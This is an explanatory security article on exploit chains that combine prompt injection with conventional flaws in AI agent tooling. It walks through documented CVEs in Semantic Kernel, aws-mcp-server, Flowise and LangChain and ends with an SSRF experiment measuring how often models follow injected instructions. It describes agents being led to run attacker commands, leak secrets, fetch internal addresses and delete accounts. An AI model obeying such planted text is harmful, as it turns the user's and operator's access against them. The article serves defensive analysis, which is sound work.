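# Exploit chains that combine prompt injection with conventional software flaws in AI agents

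## How injected text reaches a software flaw

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools in a loop. Whether it is writing code, browsing the web, or looking up a customer's order, it reads text that other people wrote. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from its user, which security researchers call prompt injection. Sometimes this only produces a wrong answer. But an agent also passes its output to ordinary software, which has flaws. A tool may run more of a command than its author intended, or open a file that it should have refused. When injected text makes the model trigger such a flaw, the two weaknesses form an exploit chain. The attacker may then run code on a machine they could not contact directly.

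### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, which engineers often call the harness, combines the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The harness executes each call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their results stay in the conversation when the user sends the next message.

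The model never runs anything, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out. It outputs text, and conventional code acts on that text with whatever permissions the code has. So if an agent deletes a file, an ordinary program carries out the deletion, and a security engineer can inspect that program in the usual way.

A web page that the agent fetches ends up in the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex attaches a role to each message to rank how much weight the model should give it, but the roles only guide the model. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

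Agents get many of their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. According to Bolin, that sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Protection against an injected instruction that reaches an MCP tool therefore depends on the checks the server's developer wrote.

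### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides prompt injection into two kinds by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types in the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page or document, and the user is often the victim. NIST says both kinds arise because developers cannot give a model data and instructions through separate channels.

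Indirect prompt injection goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Until then, most work had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person prompting it. Greshake and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and some applications they built on GPT-4, in each case by planting text where the model would retrieve it. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat in the Edge browser's sidebar even when the user could not see those instructions. An attacker can leave the text on a public page or in a code repository, or send it, for instance by email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A user can also unknowingly paste it in after copying text from a hostile site.

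Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and showed that such text could control whether and how a model called other programs. They mostly treat the model as what the attacker compromises, and give less attention to the programs behind it, which exploit chains depend on.

### Sources, sinks and confused deputies

In software security, a source is the point where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data can reach, such as a database query. According to *CWE-918*, an entry in MITRE's public Common Weakness Enumeration, automated analysis tools model how data moves through the code and search for paths from sources to sinks. If such a path exists and nothing on it checks the data adequately, the program has a taint-style vulnerability. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware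 Tool Descriptions* (2026) suggests that language models may have become a new source of untrusted input for sinks that existed long before them.

These are the conventional flaws that matter for agents:

- Command injection: a program pastes untrusted text into an operating-system command, and the system runs part of the text as a command of its own.
- Code injection: a program hands untrusted text to an interpreter, which runs it as code.
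- Path traversal: a program opens a file without checking that the path stays inside the permitted folder.
- SQL injection: a program builds a database query from untrusted text, and the database executes part of that text as instructions.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): a server fetches an address of the attacker's choosing, often one that only the server can reach.
- Server-side template injection: a web server evaluates untrusted text as a page template, which can lead to code running on the server.
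- Insecure deserialization: a program rebuilds objects from untrusted stored data, and the data determines which objects it creates.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): a web page displays untrusted text without neutralising it, and the visitor's browser runs a script hidden inside.
- Insecure direct object reference (IDOR): an application looks up a record by its identifier and never checks whether the requester may see it.
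- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the target site accepts as the visitor's own.
- XML external entity injection (XXE): a parser follows references in an untrusted XML document to local files or internal addresses.

Several of these can end in remote code execution (RCE), where an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

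In *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy insists that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler more authority. The compiler then held permissions from two sources and had no way to specify which one to use.

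An agent is in much the same position, since it holds the user's credentials while it processes a stranger's text. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* locates the weakness in a program that forwards a request without preserving who originally made it, and *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) likewise files prompt injection alongside confused-deputy attacks. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. He doubts that they can ever fully repair this one, and he advises them to plan for the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. (How far the older comparison with SQL injection holds is a separate dispute.)

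### The four links of a chain

The security firm Snyk reported a flaw, CVE-2025-5277, in an MCP server for Amazon's cloud services. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how an attacker could combine it with prompt injection.

The attacker plants instructions in a file in a code repository. A developer later pulls that file into a coding assistant's context and makes a harmless request, such as listing storage buckets. The instructions cause the model to include an extra command in an argument of its tool call. The server that receives the call fails to separate the extra command from the legitimate one and runs both with its own privileges. If the server holds cloud credentials, the attacker's command may be able to use those too.

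The chain has four links. Untrusted text enters the context (entry) and changes what the model does (steering). A tool then receives an argument or a task that it should not trust (hand-over), and the software flaw turns this into harm (effect). An MCP server often runs on the developer's own machine, where no outsider can connect to it, but an attacker can reach it through the model. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which tests such servers for taint-style flaws, assumes in its threat model that the servers sit behind an agent and that the attacker can only influence text that the agent processes.

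| Link | What happens | What defenders try there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Untrusted text gets into the agent's context | Restrict what the agent reads; scan content for injected instructions; check where files and tools come from |
| Steering | The text changes the tool that the model picks, or the arguments | Train the model to rank instructions above data; mark untrusted passages; add refusal rules to the prompt |
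| Hand-over | A tool accepts a request it should not trust | Validate arguments; require a person's approval; track untrusted data and restrict which tools it can influence |
| Effect | The flaw, or the tool's own power, does the damage | Repair the flaw; run the tool in a sandbox; cut its permissions and its network access |

Breaking any one link stops the attack, but some links can be broken more reliably than others. Whether steering succeeds depends on the model and the wording, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that susceptibility varied widely between models in an SSRF experiment. A check in ordinary code gives the same result whichever model is upstream, so they call controls in the application's own logic the most important protection and treat rules in the prompt as a guardrail. NIST similarly suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors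 will produce malicious output.

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses makes some of the same distinctions. Its entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, concerns how a program builds its prompts. A separate entry covers products that fail to validate a generative model's output, which is a failure at the hand-over to the tool. The flaw in the tool has its own entry. One chain can therefore involve three catalogued weaknesses, quite possibly in code from three different suppliers, and a fix from any one supplier may be enough to stop it.

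*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, divides the sequence into six stages rather than four links. The first two, insertion and exposure, both belong to entry here, and the third, interpretation, corresponds to steering. A single stage called activation covers everything from the tool call to the damage, which is too coarse for exploit chains because the conventional flaw lies between the two. The six stages also include persistence, which the four links omit. Planted text can stay in an agent's memory and take effect weeks after the attacker wrote it.

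Their review also found 660 places where a source explicitly matched a safeguard to an attack, but someone had tested the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, also sorts defences by the stage at which they intervene, from filters on text to monitors on execution, and tests eight of those defences.

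### Two accounts of the combination

In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian published the most detailed taxonomy of these chains so far. They call the chains LLM-mediated web attacks and divide them into eight classes by the conventional flaw each one ultimately exploits: SQL injection, XSS, template injection, command injection, IDOR, CSRF, XXE and SSRF. The taxonomy has a large omission for anyone interested in agents, because it excludes attacks that get a model to write code which the application then runs. They left these out because they don't consider them traditional web flaws.

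Their central claim is that the model usually gives an attacker a way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating a new one. This is clearly true of command injection, since the cloud server would have mishandled the same argument from any caller. The template case is similar because an application passed the model's reply to a template engine as though a developer had written it.

SQL injection fits this pattern less well. In the documented case, a chatbot's model wrote whole database queries from users' plain-language requests, so an attacker did not need to write any SQL. The application ran the queries under an account with permission to do anything. The standard repair for SQL injection is to fix the query's structure in advance and let users supply only values, which cannot help much when the model writes the structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian accept this and recommend read-only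 accounts and limits on which tables a query may touch. The decision to run model-written queries with full permissions is what "already existed" here. One can call that a flaw, but a scanner looking for badly assembled queries would not have found it.

They also separate documented cases from constructed ones, which is useful because papers on agent security often present both in the same way. They count SQL injection, XSS, template injection, command injection and IDOR as documented. They constructed the CSRF, XXE and SSRF scenarios by analogy, and of these tested only SSRF. The evidence for the documented cases varies, from a flaw with a CVE number to a single blogger's account of a shop's chatbot. SSRF may also belong with the documented cases, because MITRE already lists a case in which prompt injection in an integration framework let an attacker make the service fetch an arbitrary address.

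A year earlier McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025), in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, had called the same combination "hybrid threats". They classify attacks by how the prompt arrives, what form the malicious content takes, and whether it spreads. Hybrids are one of the forms, alongside instructions hidden in images and attacks on code generation. Unlike Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, they emphasize evasion, arguing that the combination gets past conventional security controls such as web firewalls, XSS filters and CSRF tokens (secret values that prove a request came from the site's own page).

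McHugh and both co-authors work for Preamble, which holds a patent on prompt-injection defences, and their paper recommends those defences as a foundational layer. This affiliation matters because the paper's evidence is weak. According to the abstract, benchmarks show conventional controls failing, but the benchmarks in the body measure how readily models obey embedded instructions and how many tasks a defended agent can still complete. None of them tests a firewall or a CSRF token. McHugh and colleagues also concede that few studies measure how often hybrid attacks succeed in the real world.

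In 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger got the chat interface of the Chinese company DeepSeek to display model output containing a script, which then ran in the user's browser. McHugh and colleagues use this as their main example and present it as a failure of XSS protection. But their step-by-step diagram shows the application rendering the model's output "without XSS validation", so the protection was missing at that step. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian draw the more convincing conclusion from the same incident that the page should have treated the model's output as untrusted and encoded it before display.

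The "hybrid" argument still partly holds, because a filter that inspects what the user typed can miss an attack that becomes dangerous only after the model rewrites it. Defenders can recover much of the lost protection by checking the model's output instead.

The two papers also use "CSRF" for different attacks. McHugh and colleagues use it for injected text that makes an agent perform privileged actions through its own plugins. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian use it in its usual sense: a hostile page makes a logged-in browser write a false entry into an AI assistant's memory, and the model retrieves the entry in a later session. A token that guards against forged browser requests is the right fix for the second attack but does not help against the first, which involves no such request.

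### Flawed tools, misused tools and attacks without injection

Reports on agent security tend to put three situations under one heading, although each calls for a different remedy.

The cloud server is a flawed tool because it would run commands other than the kind its developer intended. The attacker used injection to reach the flaw, but the flaw was in the server's code, and fixing it there protects every agent that connects to the server.

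Injected text can cause harm even when the tool it reaches has no flaw. Greshake and colleagues describe a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and mails it out. The function that sends mail works as its author intended, so there is nothing in it to patch. As with Hardy's compiler, the remedy is to change the permissions. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not be given.

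Some attacks on AI products involve no injection. MITRE lists an SSRF flaw in a toolkit for language models that attackers exploited in April 2026 to scan for open network ports. The attack required a server that would fetch any address and did not depend on misleading a model. The forged write to an assistant's memory also starts without injection, even if the stored text later misleads the model. The attack on the shop's chatbot arguably involves no injection either. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian label the attacker's messages prompt injection, but their sample message is a polite request for the contact details on an order, and the system behind the chatbot never checked whose order it was.

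Published counts can blur these differences. Truong-Le and colleagues assign each attack to one primary class according to its decisive mechanism. This rule is sensible for a taxonomy, but it records a chain as either prompt injection or an attack on a tool, so readers cannot tell from the class totals how many attacks needed both.

A rough test is to ask whether the attacker could have called the tool directly. If so, injection was unnecessary. If the attacker needed the agent for access and the tool then did something its author never intended, the tool is flawed. If the tool did only what it was built to do, the agent had too much authority for the text it was reading. A general-purpose shell, like the one in Codex, is an awkward case because it is built to run commands, so no command counts as malformed and validation has very little to catch. The sandbox and permissions around the shell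 limit the damage instead.

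## When model output is run as code or loaded as an object

The search function in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, turned each query into a line of Python and executed it, even though a search, unlike a shell tool, has no need to run commands. Microsoft's security researchers found this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, and built a small hotel-finding agent to demonstrate it. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator on the agent's host machine, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything else there.

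### From a city name to a Python expression

The researchers loaded hotel records into Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store. A vector store keeps each record with an embedding, a list of numbers representing the record's meaning, so that a program can find similar records. The researchers then gave the model a search function with one parameter, the city.

When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model makes a tool call to the search function with "Paris" as the city. The flaw was in the search plugin's first step, an exact filter on the city that narrows the records before the plugin compares the rest using the embeddings.

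To build the filter, the framework inserted the city into a template for a lambda expression, a one-line Python function. For Paris, this produced the text `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, which checks whether a record's city is Paris. The framework then passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, and used the result to filter the hotels.

This works with ordinary city names, so testing the search with real cities would not reveal a problem. But the framework placed the city between quotation marks inside a Python program and did not neutralise quotation marks in the city name. A value that contains one can end the quoted part early, and Python then reads whatever follows as code. Comparing the two pieces of text directly would have avoided this, because the city would never have become part of a program. Presumably the developers wanted one template for any field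 of any record.

Microsoft's researchers blame the framework for trusting the model's output, not the model, which translated a request into a tool call as its designers intended. The failure therefore occurred at the hand-over link of the chain. The researchers advise developers to treat every tool parameter that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

Steering the model is also easy in this attack. The researchers' prompt told the model to call the search function with a particular argument. The model would have called the same function for an honest user, and the parameter accepts any text, so the model only had to copy in a string. A cautious model might reject such an odd city name, but the framework didn't require it to.

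### Why the blocklist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain hostile code. Before running a filter, the framework parsed it into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of a program, and applied two checks. The whole filter had to be a lambda expression, which ruled out import statements and class definitions, and it could not contain any name on a list of dangerous identifiers. If the filter passed, the framework ran it in an environment without Python's built-in functions, such as the one that opens files.

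All of these measures failed against the researchers' prompt. The structural check covered only the outermost form of the text, but the body of a lambda can hold an expression of almost any complexity, including a harmful one. Removing the built-in functions took away only their usual names, and the capabilities behind them were still present in the same running process.

The list of forbidden names had the most general weakness, which is that a blocklist is complete only if its author has thought of every route to a dangerous operation. Python has a great many such routes, because a running program can inspect its own objects and look things up indirectly. Microsoft calls blocklists in dynamic languages "inherently fragile" for this reason. Adding the names that the researchers used would have stopped their prompt, but someone else could still have looked for others.

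The three measures depended on one another, so they provided less defence in depth than they appeared to. Once an expression avoided the listed names, the other two measures could do little to stop it. The agent evaluated the filter in its own process, so there was no further boundary between a successful expression and the host.

### Who was exposed, and the repair

Microsoft gives two conditions for the attack. The attacker must be able to influence what the agent reads, and the agent must use the search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store behind it in the default configuration. The first condition is easy to meet through direct or indirect prompt injection, but the second is much more restrictive. Only the Python version of the framework had this flaw, and an agent that kept its records in an external database did not run the vulnerable filter.

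GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists avoiding the in-memory store in production as a workaround for people who could not upgrade. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.9 out of 10. That score describes an agent that meets both conditions and should not be applied to everyone who had installed Semantic Kernel.

The repaired version, 1.39.4, came out on 10 February 2026, nine days before the flaw became public. It has four layers:

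- An allowlist of syntax: a filter may contain only safe constructs such as comparisons, true-or-false logic, arithmetic and literal values.
- An allowlist of function calls: where the syntax permits a call at all, the function must be one that the developers consider safe.
- A blocklist of attributes that let code move from an ordinary value into Python's class system.
- A restriction on names: the only bare name that a filter may use is the lambda's own parameter.

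The Paris filter passes because it contains only one parameter, one attribute, one comparison and one literal. An expression that tries to start a program has to call something or refer to something outside the record, and the first, second and fourth layers are meant to reject it even if the trick is new. One blocklist remains, now as a supplement. The developers only had to work out the few things a search filter needs, instead of everything Python can do.

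The repair still evaluates text as code, so its safety depends on the allowlists being correct. Its advantage is that users did not have to rewrite their existing agents.

Upgrading does not reveal whether somebody exploited the flaw beforehand. Microsoft tells operators to establish the period during which each agent ran a vulnerable version, and to search the host's records from that period for signs such as the agent's process starting a command shell or opening unexpected network connections. An operator who finds them should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach. (Its researchers disclosed a second flaw at the same time, CVE-2026-25592, in which the model could call a file-transfer function that developers had exposed to it by accident.)

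### Where the interpreter sits

An interpreter, in the broad sense, is any component that acts on text as instructions. Semantic Kernel had one inside a search filter. In other documented cases, the interpreter was in a command line, a template engine or a database. The repair depends a good deal on what the developer expected the model to supply.

| Case | What acted on the model's text | What the text was supposed to be | Repair |
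|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030 | Python, inside a search filter | The name of a city | Allowlists for the filter's syntax, calls and names |
| aws-mcp-server, CVE-2025-5277 | The operating system's command line | One command for Amazon's cloud | Corrected command handling |
| Template rendering | A template engine | A reply in plain text | Insert the reply into a fixed template as a value |
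| Flowise, CVE-2026-70477 | Python, on the server | A program that analyses a table | An update; in general, a sandbox |
| Prompt-to-SQL | A database | A query | Restrict the database account |

In the first and third rows, the developer wanted a value and can make sure the output is handled only as a value. In the last two, the model is supposed to write code, so a check that only detects code is useless. The command tool falls between these cases because it should run commands, but only those of a single program.

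Snyk, which found the flaw in aws-mcp-server, describes it in *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025). The previous section used this command tool to illustrate the four links of a chain. The server checked that a command began with the name of Amazon's command-line program and that it did not directly call certain critical services, but it did not check that the text contained only one command.

Snyk first confirmed the flaw by calling the server from a debugging tool. This proved that the server would run arbitrary commands, but it didn't give a remote attacker a way to send them. The planted repository file did, provided the developer explicitly referred to it in Cursor, an AI code editor, so that its text entered the prompt. Cloning the repository or asking a vague question about it was not enough.

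Cursor then asked the developer to approve the tool call. The call started with an ordinary request to list storage buckets, and Snyk expects most people would have clicked "yes". That is plausible, but Snyk demonstrated the attack in a video and did not measure how often users approve such calls. A safer approval screen would at least show clearly that the call contained two commands.

The record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) accordingly marks the flaw as needing user interaction, and gives it severity scores of 9.6 and 9.4 under two versions of CVSS. A US government note on the record from May 2025 lists no known exploitation. The server is a community project, not an Amazon product. Snyk reported the problem on 8 April 2025. Two days later the maintainer published a fix that covered only part of the vulnerable code, then fixed the rest after Snyk pointed it out. Versions 1.3.0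 and later do not have this flaw.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) covers a later flaw, CVE-2026-5058, in how aws-mcp-server handles its list of allowed commands. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that coordinates vulnerability reports, reported it to the maintainer in September 2025. The maintainer rejected the report in December, and the programme published it without a patch in March 2026, advising users to restrict interaction with the product. ZeroPath, a security company, describes a companion flaw with the same root cause and confirms it in version 1.3.0. An attacker who can connect to the server over a network can exploit CVE-2026-5058 without prompt injection, so it is a conventional flaw, not a chain. It still suggests that a command checker is hard to get right by fixing one case at a time.

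Web applications often build pages from templates, which mix fixed text with expressions that a template engine evaluates. In proper use, the developer writes the template and supplies the model's reply as a value to insert. In the case mentioned earlier, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take from the study behind AgentFuzz, a testing tool for agents, the application passed the reply to the template engine Jinja2 as the template itself.

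The attacker had to make the model output template syntax unchanged instead of answering in prose. The effect depends on the template engine, the objects the application exposes to it, and whether it runs in a sandbox. Some configurations evaluate only harmless expressions, but in the documented case the expression could run an operating-system command. The fix is simpler than for Semantic Kernel because the reply never needed to contain a working expression, so the application can use a fixed template with a slot for the reply.

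Flowise is a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models. Its CSV Agent component answers questions about a data table by having the model write Python, which the server runs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), a prompt injection could make the model write a malicious script that would get past a blocklist and run with the permissions of the server's service account. Flowise ran the generated code in Pyodide, a build of Python designed for web browsers. Browsers confine the code they run, but Flowise ran Pyodide on the server without a sandbox.

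An attacker did not need to log in, only to send a message to an application that used the component. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives 23 April 2026 as the date of the report to Flowise. The company had received another report about the same method eight weeks earlier, which Zero Day Initiative published in June as *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

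The published descriptions give different causes. Both Zero Day Initiative advisories attribute the problem to insufficient sanitising of the data that goes into the prompt. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41264* covers an earlier flaw in the same component, which Flowise fixed in version 3.1.0, and attributes it to the lack of a proper sandbox for the generated script.

The second diagnosis is more useful because cleaning the prompt is unreliable, and a developer who depends on it will soon need another patch. A sandbox limits the damage even if the model writes what the attacker wanted. A blocklist is a particularly poor substitute for a sandbox here because the component must accept complicated Python from the model to work, whereas Semantic Kernel's filter needed very little of the language.

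According to OSV, version 3.1.3 contains the fix. One machine-readable field in the same record instead gives 3.1.2, which the record also lists as affected. An automated scanner that relied on that field could report a vulnerable installation as safe.

### SQL written by the model

Database assistants carry the same risk as the CSV Agent, except that they run model-written SQL instead of Python. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) introduced the term prompt-to-SQL injection for attacks on such assistants and studied them in applications built on the LangChain framework. The revised 2025 version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, extended the work to more models and frameworks.

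According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's summary, the framework in the LangChain applications gave the model a text to complete, extracted the SQL from the completion and ran it on the database. Developers could add prompt rules against SQL statements that change or delete data, but attackers could bypass those rules with further prompt injection. A read-only database account avoids this weakness because the database enforces its permissions whatever the prompt contains.

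In an indirect version, an attacker adds a record to the database whose text imitates an answer from the system. When an ordinary user asks the assistant which jobs are available, the model reads the planted record and the assistant replies that there are none. This attack can make a service useless, but calling it SQL injection is a stretch, since every query involved may be legitimate. A read-only account for the assistant would not prevent it, because the attacker can add the record through the normal form for posting a job.

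The 2023 attacks targeted GPT-3.5, which is now only of historical interest. For the revised paper, Pedro and colleagues tested seven models that were then current and found the risk across them, so the attacks were not specific to one model. They also found vulnerabilities in five real applications. But all seven models are older than those in use in late 2026, so the results can't be used to estimate the attacks' success rate against today's models. The nearest recent evidence, the SSRF experiment by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, concerns a different flaw.

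Better models probably help against blunt attacks, such as a demand to delete a table. They seem less likely to help against a polite request for the contents of the users table, because an administrator might send the same words for a good reason, and the text does not show who is entitled to the answer. The application has to identify the user and run the query with that user's permissions. There are few public reports of anyone destroying a company's database through such an attack, possibly because victims seldom disclose these incidents.

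### Data that comes back as an object

Serialization saves an object as text or bytes, and deserialization rebuilds it. LangChain serializes objects as dictionaries, which are collections of named values, and reserves the name "lc" as a marker. When its loading functions find a dictionary with that marker, they create the LangChain object that the rest of the dictionary describes. They leave dictionaries without the marker as plain data.

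This only works if outsiders cannot insert the marker into plain data. Programmers usually prevent that by escaping, which means the saving function wraps any ordinary data containing the reserved name to mark it as data. LangChain's saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not do this. Microsoft's Defender researchers describe the result as a classic failure to separate data from control signals, so it closely resembles the missing check on quotation marks in Semantic Kernel.

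The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, had been in LangChain's core package for about two and a half years. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found it, says it lasted that long because it was an omission in the code of the saving functions. Deserialization flaws are normally in the loading functions, which the researcher had been auditing.

LangChain's own advisory, which the same database reproduces as GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), identifies the most common route from a prompt to the flaw. A model's reply carries structured fields alongside its text, including one for extra arguments and one for metadata, and an attacker can influence these fields through prompt injection. LangChain saves and reloads the fields during normal work, for instance when it streams events to another part of the application. When it reloads a field that contains the marker, it turns that field into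 an object.

A developer could be vulnerable without deliberately loading a stranger's file, because the application wrote the data itself and seemingly had good reason to trust it. Neither Cyata nor the advisory reports how often a given model would fill those fields as an attacker wished.

The most serious confirmed consequence was the theft of secrets. Programs often receive passwords and access keys through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a process. To keep keys out of saved files, LangChain lets a saved object refer to a secret by name. Before the patch, the loading function fetched the secret's value from the environment by default, so an attacker who controlled the saved data could make it fetch any variable.

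The attacker could then read the secret if the application returned the rebuilt object to them, for example as part of a conversation's history. Cyata also found a method that worked even if the attacker could not see any replies. LangChain would only create objects of classes on an allowlist, and most of those classes do nothing when an object is created. But one, in the integration package for Amazon's services, immediately contacted a web address that the saved data could specify, and could include a secret in the request.

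The two accounts differ on which packages the allowlist covered. The advisory lists three namespaces, all belonging to LangChain's general packages. Cyata's list also includes packages for individual model providers, and the network route it describes depended on one of these. Operators assessing past exposure would be safer assuming the longer list.

The advisory gives twelve vulnerable patterns of use, in versions of the core package before 0.3.81 and in versions 1.0.0 to 1.2.4. They include:

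- streaming events through the first version of LangChain's event interface, or streaming its logs (the second version of the event interface is safe);
- using its wrapper for storing message history;
- loading untrusted documents into its in-memory vector store, or cached model outputs from its community package;
- downloading untrusted configurations from LangChain Hub, a library for sharing them;
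- saving untrusted data with the affected functions and loading it again in the developer's own code.

The patch escapes the marker on saving, which closes the reported flaw. The maintainers also changed three defaults on loading. The loader now creates only objects from a narrower allowlist, doesn't read environment variables unless the developer asks it to, and rejects Jinja2 templates. These changes broke some existing applications, but they were justified because they limit what an attacker can do with another escaping mistake, and one was later found. LangChain's JavaScript version had a similar flaw, tracked as CVE-2025-68665.

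### Leaked secrets and code execution

Cyata, which found CVE-2025-68664, demonstrated that the flaw can disclose secrets but did not find a way to run code through the loading function alone. Secondary reports often go further and describe the flaw as a way to run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that it "allows remote attackers to achieve arbitrary code execution".

The stronger claim has a basis. One class on the allowlist holds a prompt template, which can use Jinja2, and Jinja2 can run Python when it renders a template. An attacker could therefore have planted a hostile template object, but creating the object does not render it, so the application would have had to use the template afterwards. Cyata suspected a direct route might exist and invited other researchers to look for one.

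Red Hat's severity score for the LangChain flaw fits the narrower claim better than Red Hat's own description does. CVSS rates a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and Red Hat rates these high, low and none. Somebody who can run arbitrary code on a server can usually also alter its data and shut it down, and the record for aws-mcp-server lists all three effects as high. The US National Vulnerability Database scores the LangChain flaw at 8.2 and Red Hat scores it at 9.3, but they agree on those three ratings and differ only on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component.

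After an attack that may have exposed environment variables, the operator has to replace the keys stored in them and check how anyone has used those keys. If the attacker may have run code, the operator can't trust anything on the machine, and replacing keys on it could give the attacker the new ones. Stolen cloud credentials can also lead to code execution elsewhere, but that takes a further step and depends on what the credentials permit.

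A second LangChain flaw, CVE-2026-44843, became public in May 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), some older parts of the framework still loaded saved data with the broadest available allowlist. The release that fixed this also corrected a mistake in the check for secret markers that had given attackers another way around the escaping the December patch was meant to guarantee.

The main flaw could be exploited only under stricter conditions than its predecessor. An application had to accept structured data from outside, pass it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed form, preserve the attacker's nested structure in its records, and use one of the older interfaces that reloaded those records. An application that converted each incoming message to a plain string was unlikely to be vulnerable. This ordinary input validation works here because chat messages have no legitimate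 need to contain LangChain objects.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) lists among the realistic effects an attack in which the software flaw comes first and delivers the prompt injection. The attacker sends structured data that LangChain rebuilds as a chat message, possibly one with the system role, and stores in the conversation's history. The model reads the message in a later exchange as though the developer had put it there.

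Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the fix. The maintainers are retiring the three older interfaces instead of trying to make them safe. They also plan to require every caller of the loading functions to specify which kinds of object it expects.

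## When the model chooses an address, a record or page content

An application that never runs anything a model writes can still be open to attack. A tool may fetch a web address that the model supplies, or look up an order by a number the model passes on. A web page may display the model's reply. In each case, a component with more access than the attacker acts on the model's output, and the harm depends on what that component can reach or who sees the result.

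### Addresses that only the server can reach

Many organisations run internal services that accept any request from a trusted network without a login. Some of these listen only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself, so other machines can't reach them directly. Cloud servers have a metadata address, where programs on the server can look up its settings and sometimes credentials.

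An agent's tools often run inside this boundary. When a tool fetches an internal address, the service there receives a request from a trusted machine, and nothing in the request shows that an outsider chose the address. An outsider who cannot connect to the service directly therefore only has to get the model to choose the service's address. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF) with the agent as the confused deputy.

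Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian measured how readily models would do this. In April 2026 they ran TicketOracle, a web application they had built for the test, in which an AI assistant answers questions about concerts. The model's only tool requested a web address and returned the start of the response. An administrative service on the same server, reachable only through the loopback address, could list users and create or delete users and events.

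The attacker had no login, but could send chat messages and post concert reviews. In every scenario the attacker supplied the internal address in full, having guessed it from common naming habits, so the models did not have to discover anything. The five scenarios were:

- Port probing: the assistant's reply reveals whether a service is listening on a given port.
- Data leak: the assistant reads out user records from the administrative service.
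- State change: the assistant deletes something, such as a user account, and confirms it.
- Blind request: the assistant triggers the same kind of change, but the service returns an empty response, so only a log shows that it happened.
- Planted review: the attacker puts an instruction in a review, and the model reads it when an ordinary user asks about the concert.

Each of seven models went through ten trials per scenario. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

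| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
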